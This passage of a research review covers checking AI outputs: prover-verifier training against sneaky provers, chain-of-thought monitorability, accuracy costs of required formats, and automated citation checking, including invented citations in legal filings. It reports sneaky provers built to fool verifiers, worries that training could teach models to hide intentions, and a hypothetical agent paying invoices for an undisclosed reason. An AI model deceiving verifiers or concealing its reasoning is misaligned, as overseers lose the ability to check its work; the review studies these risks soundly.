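To test soundness, Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers against the finished verifiers, using three rewards. After the first round, none of these attacks beat a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size within 8,000 training steps. Two of the three kept beating a verifier a thousandth of the prover's size until round 4. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes between a guarantee that limits false acceptances for every possible prover and one that limits the average error over a set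 of tasks. Kirchner and colleagues have evidence that their verifiers take more computing power to fool after training, but they have neither guarantee.

People can get a stronger guarantee by writing the verifier by hand. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes one such method, Self-Proving Models, in which a fixed verifier queries the model about each answer at the time of use and must reject wrong answers from any prover. But someone has to specify that verifier first, which raises the same difficulty as the paint problem.

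The human evidence is also limited, because the main study used no sneaky solutions. The finding that people got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's flaws comes from an earlier pilot with ten contractors, who had a minute for each solution. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected their judgements, as Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge. There is decent evidence that the game makes an honest model's solutions easier to judge, but very little about how well people would judge solutions from a model that had learned to deceive them.

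A bigger limitation is that both rewards depend on c, which the researchers could calculate only because they knew the right answers. When they rewarded a prover for the verifier's score alone, its solutions became more convincing while its accuracy fell below 20%. So the method needs known answers in training, but people most need a verifier for problems whose answers nobody knows. Kirchner and colleagues hope that models trained to explain clearly on problems with known answers will also do so on other problems, but they trained on only one set of school problems and did not test this.

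### A solver and a translator

Kirchner and colleagues suggested avoiding the legibility tax by letting one model find the answer and training another to turn its working into something readable. Kim and Lee, at the Korean university KAIST, built such a system. They trained a solver for correctness alone, then froze it and trained a translator, which receives the problem and the solver's working and writes a solution for the verifier to check.

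In Kim and Lee's game, the translator has two roles. The faithful translator must keep the solver's answer and argue for it convincingly, even when it is wrong, which leaves the verifier to catch the error. The sneaky translator must argue convincingly for a wrong answer, and it receives the true answer so that it knows what to avoid.

Kim and Lee also changed the definition of completeness. Kirchner and colleagues' definition requires the helpful prover to be right every time, while the new one only requires the verifier to accept correct solutions. The new definition fits real systems better, since a model that fails on some problems can still be fully checkable if the verifier rejects its failures.

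Kim and Lee used Llama 2, a small open model from 2023, as solver and translator, and a smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters as verifier. They tested the system on 1,024 school math problems.

| System | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 before training | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One prover for both tasks, as in the older method | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so almost no accuracy was lost. This result is less impressive because the translator was given that answer and told to end with it.

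The 22.3% is also a doubtful measure of the older method. The solver works through a problem before the translator writes anything, but the single prover had to write its checkable solution straight away. Kim and Lee note that this lack of prior reasoning may be another main cause of the lower score. They also changed several details of the older method, including the models, the instructions and the verifier's loss, and trained it for four rounds, compared with eight for the translator. Their version scored about 35 points below the solver, whereas the loss in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment was about 20 points.

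The experiment most needed to show that the translations are easier to check, but Kim and Lee did not test this with people. They publish a few samples instead. In one problem, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question is how many it lent in total. The solver worked out 3 × 42 = 126, added 42 and answered 168. The final faithful translation keeps the multiplication, leaves out the addition and answers 168. The sneaky translation from the same round also shows only the multiplication but answers 126, so a reader has to do the missing addition to tell which answer is right.

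Kim and Lee consider the shorter translation an improvement because it is more direct. The reward doesn't penalize the missing step, since the training labels depend only on the final answer. A verifier that can add 42 and 126 itself may accept the solution without that step, but on a harder problem a reader might need the step that was left out. One sample is weak evidence about the average translation, but it shows why accuracy and matching answers are not enough to establish that a solution is checkable.

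As of December 2026, no one appears to have repeated either experiment with a current model or tested whether a translator helps people. Both experiments used only models that are weak by today's standards, so the size of the legibility tax on a frontier model is unknown, as is whether a translator would remove it.

### Clear reasoning in newer models

Some indirect evidence comes from models that nobody trained to be checkable. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,396 pieces of written reasoning from 12 open models on mathematics, science and logic questions. They cut each one off at many points, gave the beginning to a much weaker model, and recorded how often it finished the problem correctly. Reasoning that skips steps should help a weaker model less.

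More accurate models tended to write less helpful reasoning, though the correlation was weak (−0.39). The most accurate, GPT-OSS-120B, answered 81% of the questions correctly but ranked eleventh of 12 for helpfulness. Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 tied for third in accuracy, at 70%, and ranked first and third for helpfulness. Accuracy and legibility therefore don't have to conflict, at least when the reader is a machine. Both models wrote at great length, so a person may need more time to read their reasoning.

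Roytburg and colleagues then asked small models to judge whether reasoning was correct. On mathematics, the small models were less likely to mark correct reasoning as wrong when it came from a model that ranked high for helpfulness. On graduate-level science questions, this advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for length. A small model can redo a division, but it can't use a clear explanation to confirm a chemistry fact it doesn't know. Training for clarity may therefore help most with reasoning that a reader can retrace step by step, while factual claims need a source.

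These results are correlations, so they do not prove that making a model's reasoning more helpful would make it easier to check. The study also used no human readers, and it left out the leading commercial models, whose makers publish only summaries of the reasoning.

### How the model reached its answer

Tom and Jerry can rely on a valid solution without knowing how the model found it, as with the factors of 8,051. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility, which lets a reader verify that a solution is correct, from explainability, which gives an account of the model's own reasoning, whether or not that reasoning is correct. A model can have either one without the other. They argue that correctness matters more in high-stakes settings.

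A translator's text is legible, but it may not explain how the solver reached its answer. Kim and Lee instruct the translator to give the same reasoning the solver used, but the reward tests only whether the answers match, so their 99.8% "faithfulness" is just the rate of matching answers. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) uses "faithfulness" more strictly, to mean that written reasoning reflects the model's actual reasoning. It distinguishes faithfulness from legibility and from coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning the model needed. The library translation is legible but leaves out some of that reasoning.

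The difference matters when people read a model's reasoning to find out what the model is doing rather than to check an answer. The agent that pays invoices could attach a valid justification to every payment and still favor one supplier for a reason it never wrote down.

Training for legibility may even make this harder to detect. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that rewarding a model for how its written reasoning looks may make that reasoning a less faithful record of its decisions. Rewarding the final output can have a similar effect, because the reasoning and the output come partly from the same weights. Kirchner and colleagues' prover reasons and explains in one text, so training acts directly on its reasoning. The researchers worried that such pressure could teach a model to hide its intentions, which is one reason they proposed a translator. Kim and Lee freeze the solver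 before training the translator, so that training cannot change how the solver reasons. Protecting the solver's reasoning in this way is a better argument for a translator than their accuracy figures are.

However, a translator can work only with what the solver writes down, and models can now do more of their reasoning without writing it. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models can increasingly solve hard problems with no visible working. In an OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that this ability grows as the underlying models get better at predicting text. They expect written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring more capable systems.

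## Does a required format make models less capable?

A developer can make a model's output parse without training the model, by restricting which words it can write. Like the legibility tax, this can reduce accuracy. The format tax is the accuracy or quality a model loses when it has to answer in a set format instead of free text. In experiments since 2024, it has ranged from nothing to more than half of a model's correct answers. Most of the loss disappears if the model can finish reasoning before it starts writing in the format. Researchers disagree about whether the harm comes from asking for the format or from enforcing it.

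### How constrained decoding works

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software uses these probabilities to pick one. Constrained decoding blocks every token that would break the required grammar. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (Geng, Josifoski and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method, in which a parser reads the text so far and returns the tokens that may come next. In the record for invoice 118, the parser would allow a digit after `"amount":` but not the word "about". The software then sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and scales up the others so that they add up to 1.

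For a token xₜ that follows the text x₁…xₜ₋₁, this masking gives the probability

q(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) = p(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) · 1[xₜ is allowed] / Zₜ

where p is the model's own probability, 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false, and Zₜ is the total probability of the allowed tokens. Ideally, the software would take the model's distribution over complete texts and remove only the invalid ones:

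p*(x) = p(x) · 1[x is valid] / Z

Here Z is the chance that the model produces a valid text when writing freely. You can sample from this distribution by letting the model write freely and discarding the invalid texts, but that takes far too long when valid texts are rare.

The two formulas differ because masking ignores how likely the model is to finish a text validly. Suppose the agent must fill in an invoice's status, and the schema allows only "unpaid" and "disputed". The documents are confusing, so the model would most likely write "unclear". It gives the first token "un" a probability of 0.9 and "disp" 0.1. After "un", it would complete "unpaid" with a probability of only 0.01, while after "disp", it would complete "disputed" with a probability of 0.9.

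| Status | Model writing freely | With masking | Ideal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| unpaid | 0.9% | 90% | 9.1% |
| disputed | 9% | 10% | 90.9% |
| "unclear" or anything else | 90.1% | 0% | 0% |

Masking allows "un" because the valid word "unpaid" begins with it, and then forces the model to complete that word. As a result, the model writes "unpaid" in the record 90% of the time, although without masking it would write "disputed" ten times as often as "unpaid".

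To get the ideal distribution, the software would have to multiply each token's probability by Φ, the chance that the model will end with a valid text after that token. For "un" this gives 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and for "disp" 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so "un" should come up 0.009/0.099 of the time, or about 9%. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves that masking gives the ideal distribution only if Φ is the same for every allowed token, and that no efficient general method for computing Φ is likely to exist. The paper also measures how far masking moved the model Qwen3-8B from the ideal distribution, using sets of JSON texts small enough to list in full. The distance was between 0.17 and 0.68 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

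*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) credits Park and colleagues with showing this distortion in 2024. Park's group also proposed a correction that learns from repeated samples, but it can need thousands of them. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) presented a faster correction, which uses a very small model trained to estimate Φ from the parser state that the software already has to track. On database queries and a formal logic language, it cut the average distortion to between a fifth and a quarter of what masking produced, and it took at most 1.25 times as long. Park's correction took up to 20 times as long.

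Such corrections would not help much with the invoice, because even the ideal distribution excludes "unclear", which the model would have written about nine times in ten. The developer can solve this by adding "unclear" to the schema.

### What a format costs in accuracy

A distorted distribution doesn't necessarily produce more wrong answers, so researchers have also measured accuracy. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that strict formats made the models of that time worse at reasoning tasks but could help with classification, where a fixed list of labels prevents some errors. When models answered freely and then converted the answer to the required format, they did about as well as with free text alone. In much of the later work, researchers blamed constrained decoding and tried to fix it.

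In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested whether constrained decoding causes the loss of accuracy when a format is required. They gave each model a plain question, then the question with a request for a format, and then the same request with the format enforced by the decoder. If accuracy falls when the prompt only asks for the format, the decoder can't have caused that drop. They tested ten models on 500 competition mathematics problems, 198 graduate-level science questions, 500 logic puzzles and 500 writing tasks. The formats were JSON, XML (which wraps each value in named tags), Markdown (light markup for headings and lists) and LaTeX (a typesetting language).

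Six of the models were open, with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Lee and colleagues compared these models' formatted answers with their free-text answers on the three reasoning tasks, in 144 combinations of model, task, format and enforcement. Accuracy was significantly lower with the format in 72 combinations and higher in 4. Asking for the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Across all prompts, enforcement raised the share of outputs in the right format from 55.7% to 92.2% but lowered accuracy from 57.3% to 55.7%.

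Some of the apparent loss came from the scoring. At first a fixed program marked the mathematics answers, and it missed correct ones in unfamiliar markup, such as "10%" where "10" was expected. When Lee and colleagues replaced the program with a language model, the average loss in mathematics fell from 10.1 points to 6.6.

The formatted answers also tended to be shorter, with fewer tokens than the free-text answer to the same question in 71% of cases. Right answers turned into wrong ones most often where the length had changed most. Lee and colleagues conclude that asking for a format displaces or redirects reasoning that a model would otherwise write down. They did not vary the length directly, so this explanation is likely but not proven.

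Letting the model answer in free text and then asking it to convert its answer to the required format significantly raised accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and lowered it in 2. Turning on the model's thinking, the reasoning it does before its visible response, raised accuracy in 43 and lowered it in 11. But thinking also helps a model that answers in free text, so free text after thinking is the fairer baseline. Compared with that baseline, requiring the format after thinking changed a model's average score on a task by between −3 and +8 points, and most changes were close to zero.

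The newer closed models lost nothing on average when the prompt merely asked for a format.

| Model | Free text | Change when asked for a format | Change when the format was enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

GPT-5.4 nano's 15.9-point loss comes entirely from the formats other than JSON. On mathematics, enforced XML cut its score from 88.9% to 29.5%, while enforced JSON raised it slightly. Under the XML grammar, the model wrote less than half as much as usual and filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints," all of which would pass a form check. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the model's structured output mainly on JSON. A rule that required a less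 common format could therefore make a model much less accurate, even if it handles JSON well.

### Why the studies disagree

Fan (2026) argues in *Capacity, Not Format* that a required format lowers a model's performance when the model has to write the structure before it has finished reasoning, mainly on problems near the limit of its ability. On easy school problems, JSON changed no model's score by more than 4 points. On 100 hard competition problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with or without JSON, but Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5% with JSON, and GPT-4o mini fell from 62.3% to 34.3%.

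The result for Haiku 4.5 differs from that of Lee and colleagues, who found that the same model lost nothing on mathematics. Most of the difference comes from how long the answers had to be. Lee and colleagues required only a reasoning field and an answer field, and allowed 8,192 tokens. Fan's instructions were 1,774 characters long and required the known values, an approach and a verification of every step. Fan allowed 2,048 tokens, which cut off 49% of Haiku's JSON responses. Haiku scored 84.0% with 8,192 tokens, and 90.3% with a short schema that had a single reasoning field, slightly better than with free text.

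Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, describes nearly making a similar mistake. In the first run, Qwen3-8B solved only 27.2% of a set of school problems in free text, when it normally solves about 92%. Verma had left the model's thinking switched on, and the token limit cut the model off before it reached an answer.

GPT-4o mini scored 53.7% when Fan asked for all the same parts in ordinary prose, 19 points more than in JSON, so the length of the instructions doesn't explain its loss in JSON. Cut-off answers don't explain it either, because the model's score barely changed when Fan raised the length limit. When the model reasoned first and wrote the JSON afterwards, it recovered 87% of the loss.

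A later rerun weakens the evidence that Sonnet is immune. With the long schema, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, down from 93% originally. Fan attributes the drop to changes on Anthropic's servers, but Sonnet's other scores stayed the same. A drop only with the long schema is what a format tax would look like.

Claude Opus 4.7 is the strongest model in any of these studies. On 133 problems from the AIME competition, its score fell from 96.2% to 91.0% when it answered in JSON, a net loss of seven problems. It also lost 4 points on graduate-level science questions. Each drop could be chance on its own, and although the combined result is statistically significant, Fan combined them only as an exploratory analysis. With thinking switched on, the AIME gap narrowed to 2.3 points. These figures suggest, but don't establish, that JSON slightly lowers strong models' accuracy on very hard problems, and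 they come from a model that is no longer the best available.

Verma attributes the loss in capability to the decoder enforcing a format, rather than to the request for one. On 200 school problems, two of three open models did better when asked for JSON and the third did slightly worse, but all three did worse when the decoder enforced it.

| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
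| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

Lee and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B, and asking for JSON lowered its score on competition mathematics by about 9 points. Those problems are much harder for the model, so both results fit Fan's view that a format matters most near a model's limits. Llama-3.1-8B's loss of 25.3 points is one model's result on one set of easy problems. It shows that a developer has to test the particular model, but it isn't enough to overturn Lee and colleagues' average.

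Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, reach the most favorable result for enforcement. They gave eleven open models the same prompt and the same required format, with the constraint switched on or off. Constrained decoding did as well or better every time. They also give a proof. Let y* be the correct answer, written as T tokens, and hold the model's reasoning fixed. Masking then gives y* the probability

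q(y*) = p(y*) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T) ≥ p(y*)

because no Zₜ is greater than 1. This is compatible with the distortion in the invoice example. If "disputed" is the correct status, masking raises its probability from 9% to 10%. The correct answer has become slightly more likely, even though a wrong one has gained far more.

The proof assumes that the schema allows the correct answer, so it fails if the right status is "unclear" and the schema doesn't include that option. It also assumes that the model's reasoning is the same with and without the constraint, which may not be true when the model has to reason inside the JSON.

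Nguyen and colleagues also marked an answer wrong whenever it did not parse, while Lee and colleagues gave credit for a right answer in a broken format. This makes a large difference for some models. Gemma 2 9B scored 0% on school mathematics when the prompt only asked for JSON, because almost none of its outputs parsed. With the format enforced, it scored 86.7%. Nguyen and colleagues point out that some outputs fail only because the model wraps its JSON in the marks that set off code in Markdown. A payment system that reads JSON can't use that output, but a developer could remove the marks with a line of code. The strict score is right for software that can't remove them, and the lenient score is better for judging whether the format has damaged the reasoning.

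The gains were more consistent when the constraint also carried information about the answer. In one task, models had to join the last letters of four names. Enforcing JSON alone did not improve Llama 3 8B's score, but requiring exactly four letters raised it from 53.6% to 71.0%. One model correctly listed a, a, d and y but then wrote "aaday", which the constraint changed to "aady". A schema that lists the permitted currencies could help similarly.

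Enforcing a format helps less when a model picks the wrong action. Verma measured how often models called software tools correctly. Llama and Mistral models already wrote calls that parsed, and enforcing a schema did not make their calls more correct. For Qwen3-8B, enforcement raised the share of valid calls by 15.5 percentage points but the share of correct calls by only 5.5.

Lee et al., Fan et al. and Nguyen et al. all find that weaker models do better when they reason first and format their answer afterwards. The clearest case is Qwen3-1.7B on the four-names task, where it scored 9.8% when it had to reason inside enforced JSON and 65.2% when it reasoned freely and only its answer had to follow the format.

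### Answers without any reasoning

A format that lets a model write only the answer limits which problems it can solve. A language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. If the format allows only "yes" or "no", the model gets one pass through those layers, however large the problem is. Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues proved in *CRANE* (2025) that a model restricted to a finite set of answers can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve.

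Deciding whether you can drive from one point to another in a city of one-way streets is probably outside this class. A short program can do it by marking every point reachable from the start, but the number of steps grows with the city. If two particular complexity classes are different, as experts believe, no model of this kind can answer correctly for every city when it has to answer immediately. This limit disappears if the model can write down its steps, because for any step-by-step procedure, some model with a fixed number of layers can carry it out by writing one token per step.

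The theorem concerns problems of unlimited size. It doesn't show that a particular model will fail on a map with ten streets, or that a model with room to reason will succeed. As a simple remedy, Banerjee and colleagues add a part to the grammar for free reasoning before the answer, which still has to obey the original rules. In their tests on symbolic mathematics and logic, this scored up to 10 points higher than the alternatives. Anthropic's interface has much the same effect when thinking is on, because the schema applies only to the final response.

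Fan's experiments show how much accuracy can fall when a format leaves no room for reasoning. GPT-4o solved 56.3% of the hard problems in free text, but 17.0% when the JSON had a field for the answer only. Adding a field for reasoning raised that to 58.7%. GPT-4o mini dropped from 60% to 10% when the interface forced it to reply with a function call, because in practice it then wrote only the call's arguments. Other models lost little or nothing with the answer-only schema, but Fan requested that schema without enforcing it, so those models may have written their reasoning outside the JSON.

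### Writing quality

Reasoning first helps less with prose. Lee and colleagues had five models complete writing tasks as LaTeX documents, and an AI judge's quality scores fell by 4.8 to 15.7 points. The losses were about the same when the judge scored the text with the markup removed, so the models had written worse prose and the judge was not simply reacting to the markup.

Thinking beforehand did not help the models, which still lost between 6.5 and 18.6 points. A model can work out a sum while thinking and copy the result into a field, but it probably can't prepare a whole essay that way, so it still has to compose the prose and the markup together. When the models wrote the text first and converted it in a second step, they lost between 0.5 and 7.0 points. No human readers took part. LaTeX also needs markup throughout a document, so these losses may be larger than those from writing a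 paragraph into a single JSON field.

### Tokens and time

Converting an answer in a second step takes another call to the model and roughly doubles the number of tokens, according to Lee and colleagues. Nguyen and colleagues tested a way to do it in one call. The software lets the model write freely until it produces the token that would normally end its response, then constrains it to write a short JSON answer. This added fewer than 15 tokens and was at least as accurate as two calls on most of their tests.

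Masking now slows generation fairly little. On a current system, it reduced the number of tokens per second by between 5% and 21%, whereas Verma had expected a reduction of at least half, in line with older estimates. A long schema can add more overhead than that through extra tokens alone, since the model has to fill in every field each time. With Fan's long schema, GPT-4o mini wrote 13% more tokens than it did in free text and solved little more than half as many problems.

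## What can a machine check about claims and citations?

A schema can require a source for every claim, but a model can cite one that doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim. Software can catch an invented source by looking it up. A person or a trained verifier has to judge whether a real source supports the claim, and either can be wrong.

### Checking one answer

Suppose a lawyer asks an AI system how US federal appeals courts treat lawyers who cite cases that an AI invented. The system answers: "The Second Circuit referred one such lawyer to its Grievance Panel. Appeals courts do not fine lawyers for this (*Park v. Kim*, 91 F.4th 610)."

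The software first splits the answer into claims, usually one per sentence, and links each claim to a source. Both sentences here depend on the same citation. The software then runs four checks.

| Check | Method | "Referred one such lawyer" | "Do not fine lawyers" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Lookup | Yes | Yes |
| Is it relevant? | Model | Yes | Yes |
| Does it support the claim? | Model | Yes | No, it covers one court's decision in one case |
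| Does the answer leave out contrary evidence? | Search, then model | Yes, other appeals courts have imposed fines | Yes, and those fines show that the claim is false |

A program can easily look up a court case by its citation, because "91 F.4th 610" means page 610 of volume 91 in a standard series of law reports. The program also has to compare the case names, since a model can attach an invented name to a real page number. A real case may still fail the lookup if the database is incomplete.

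A model has to read the opinion to check whether it supports the claims. The Fifth Circuit (2026), another appeals court, summarizes *Park* as a referral of a lawyer who had failed to check whether her argument was valid. That summary supports the first sentence but not the second.

The contrary evidence is outside the cited source, so the program has to search for it. A search that finds nothing does not prove that no contrary case exists. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, lists a $2,500 penalty from the Fifth Circuit in February 2026 and a Ninth Circuit decision from June that fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practice before that court for six months.

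Machines can check whether cited works exist across a large part of the scientific literature. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. By a conservative estimate, 146,932 references from 2025 alone pointed to works that do not exist, and journals and preprint servers had caught only a fraction of them.

### Working links and unsupported claims

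In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models as research agents, which search the web and write a report with citations. The models wrote in Markdown, where links and footnotes follow fixed patterns, so a parser could extract the citations without a language model. The parser first tidies the spacing and removes blocks of code, because brackets in code can look like citations. It then builds a tree of the document, collects every link and numbered note, merges duplicates, and splits the text into sentences. It also applies a citation at the end of a passage to the uncited sentences before it, since models often use one reference for several sentences.

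The software then fetched each cited page and scored every pair of claim and citation as 0 or 1 on three measures:

- **Link Works** is 1 if the address returns readable content. This takes no language model, but a paywall or a blocked request scores 0 even if the page exists.
- **Relevant Content** is 1 if a language model, given up to 5,000 characters of the page, decides that the page and the claim are about the same topic.
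- **Fact Check** is 1 if a language model finds that the page supports the facts, numbers and dates in the claim. It is 0 if the page contradicts them or doesn't mention them, or if the model is uncertain.

The results for seven of the models show how much these measures can differ. The second column gives the share of questions for which each model produced a report with valid citations.

| Model | Cited report produced | Link Works | Relevant Content | Fact Check |
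|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

Every link from GPT-5.4 worked and nearly all led to a relevant page, but more than half of the claims failed when checked against that page. The model would have met a requirement that only tested whether links work.

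The Fact Check figures are rough. Onweller and colleagues calibrated the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand. The parser can wrongly attach a citation to an earlier sentence, which would make the scores too low. The questions came from a set of 130, but every success rate is a multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests that each model answered only about 30 of them. Stronger models have come out since.

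More searching made the citations worse. Onweller and colleagues let two models make between 2 and 150 tool calls per report. As the number of calls rose, GPT-5.4's Fact Check score fell from 79% to 17% and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%, while the scores for working links and relevance stayed above 92%. The researchers blame information overload, but a model that has read more may also make more specific claims, which are harder to support.

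### Which agent makes the error

Many research systems divide the work among several agents. A searcher condenses web pages, a researcher turns the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. An error in the report can come from any of them. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced errors to their origin by comparing each agent's sentences with what that agent had received, instead of with the original web pages. They distinguish four kinds of error:

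1. In a hallucination, nothing the agent received fully supports the sentence.
2. In uncited input reliance, the sentence depends on material that reached the agent without a citation.
3. In an uncited output, the material had a citation and the agent dropped it.
4. With insufficient citations, the agent kept some of the citations the sentence needs and lost others.

Researchers tested three open-source systems on 20 research tasks, sampling up to 10 sentences per agent for each task. Agents that condensed one document at a time did best, with errors in 0.9% to 14.9% of their sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the search agent also summarized all the pages found for a query, and 62.0% of the sentences in those summaries had errors.

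In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports began with the orchestrator, even though the researcher made errors in 70.8% of its sentences and the orchestrator in only 30.9%. This is possible because many of the researcher's notes never reach the report. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations, and the rest were lost or missing citations.

Hirsch and colleagues then told the orchestrator not to use information without a citation and gave it raw excerpts from the sources instead of the researcher's notes. The share of claims with adequate citations rose by about 5 percentage points, and the reports got no worse in other ways.

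The error rates depend on a model's verdicts, as they do in Onweller and colleagues' work. The automated method chose the same label as people did for 76% of 50 sentences. That is accurate enough to find the weakest agent in a system, but if a law required rejecting outputs based on such verdicts, decisions about individual sentences would often be wrong.

### Supported claims and missing sources

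A report can support every claim it makes and still leave out most of the evidence. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) measured claim support and coverage of the evidence separately for Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters that runs on a laptop. The model had to write a cited brief on the topic of each of 63 recent papers. The works in each paper's reference list, about 18 on average, counted as the sources the model should have cited.

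If C is the set of sources that the brief cites and G is the paper's reference list, then

faithfulness = supported claims / cited claims

recall = |C ∩ G| / |G|

coverage = faithfulness × recall

Chaganti varied how much of each source the model could read.

| Characters shown per source | Faithfulness | Recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.446 | 0.403 | 0.179 |
| 800 | 0.554 | 0.392 | 0.216 |
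| 1,200 | 0.572 | 0.394 | 0.219 |
| 1,500 | 0.581 | 0.396 | 0.222 |

Reading more of each source raised faithfulness from 0.45 to 0.58. Coverage rose at first and then stayed near 0.22, because recall did not improve. The search found fewer than half of the listed works, and the model could not cite the rest.

When Chaganti gave the model the listed works directly, coverage rose to 0.328 and faithfulness stayed at 0.58. A checker that reads only the cited sources would therefore rate the two sets of briefs equally, even though one set used far more of the relevant literature.

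Correcting the briefs afterwards did not solve this. Chaganti tried deleting unsupported claims, rewriting them and moving their citations. All three raised faithfulness but lost some of the right sources, and coverage stayed near 0.19 in that test. In the main experiment, more than half of the sentences had no citation, so they were not counted in the faithfulness score. A model can satisfy a requirement that covers only cited claims by citing less.

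These scores come from a very small model, and a stronger one would probably do better. Coverage also measures missing sources in general, because a reference list does not mark which works disagree with a claim. A brief could therefore score well and still omit the one study that contradicts it. The original papers may have omitted that study too.

### What citations do to readers

Readers seldom check for themselves whether a source supports a claim. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions and rated how much they trusted the answers. They used the mouse to check citations in only 9.77% of the answers that had any, though 42.1% of the participants who saw citations checked at least one.

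*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The students paid the most attention to ChatGPT's references, but they hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. Twelve students are too few for a precise rate, but the study recorded what they did, not what they said they did. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American users of AI about their habits. Almost 95% said they verified answers some of the time, 14 people said they always did and 39 said they never did.

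Experts also skip this work. *GhostCite* (2026) reports that 76.7% of the 30 peer reviewers it surveyed did not check references thoroughly.

Citations make readers trust an answer more, even when the citations are bad. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed AI-generated search answers to a representative sample of 4,927 Americans. Adding references raised trust, and broken or invented references raised it as much as valid ones. Ding and colleagues also found that people trusted answers more with citations, including citations taken at random from other people's questions. But their participants trusted random citations less than valid ones, perhaps because they could hover over a citation and see that its web address was about an unrelated topic.

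Showing sources may affect readers' trust only slightly and briefly. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 people a single chatbot answer with various labels for sources or confidence. The labels slightly changed how people rated the chatbot, but the difference disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. Outside an experiment, nobody tells readers whether an answer is right, so a rule that required citations without checking them could lead readers to trust wrong answers more.

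### Invented cases in court filings

Courts have more experience with fabricated citations than most institutions. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of court decisions about AI-invented material. It contained 2,334 cases in late November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026), up from about 712 eleven months earlier (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025).

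The numbers now seem to be falling. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth, and Charlotin largely attributes the decline to better models and tools. The latest figures may still rise, because Charlotin has probably been adding decisions long after their dates. Subtracting the 2026 cases from the total leaves 944 older ones, over 200 more than the database held last December. The database covers only cases in which a court noticed the problem and wrote about it.

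Most courts have responded by making lawyers promise to check. LawNext's *Florida Supreme Court Tackles AI Hallucinations with New Rule* (2026) reports that anyone who signs a filing in Florida must now state that the authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". New York's rule of June 2026 lets lawyers use AI without disclosing it but makes them verify the result, according to LexBlog (2026). From the start of 2027, the Tenth Circuit will go further by requiring lawyers and people representing themselves to certify that a human verified every authority and quotation, according to Henderson's *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (2026). If they break the rule, the court can strike the document, impose a fine or dismiss the appeal.

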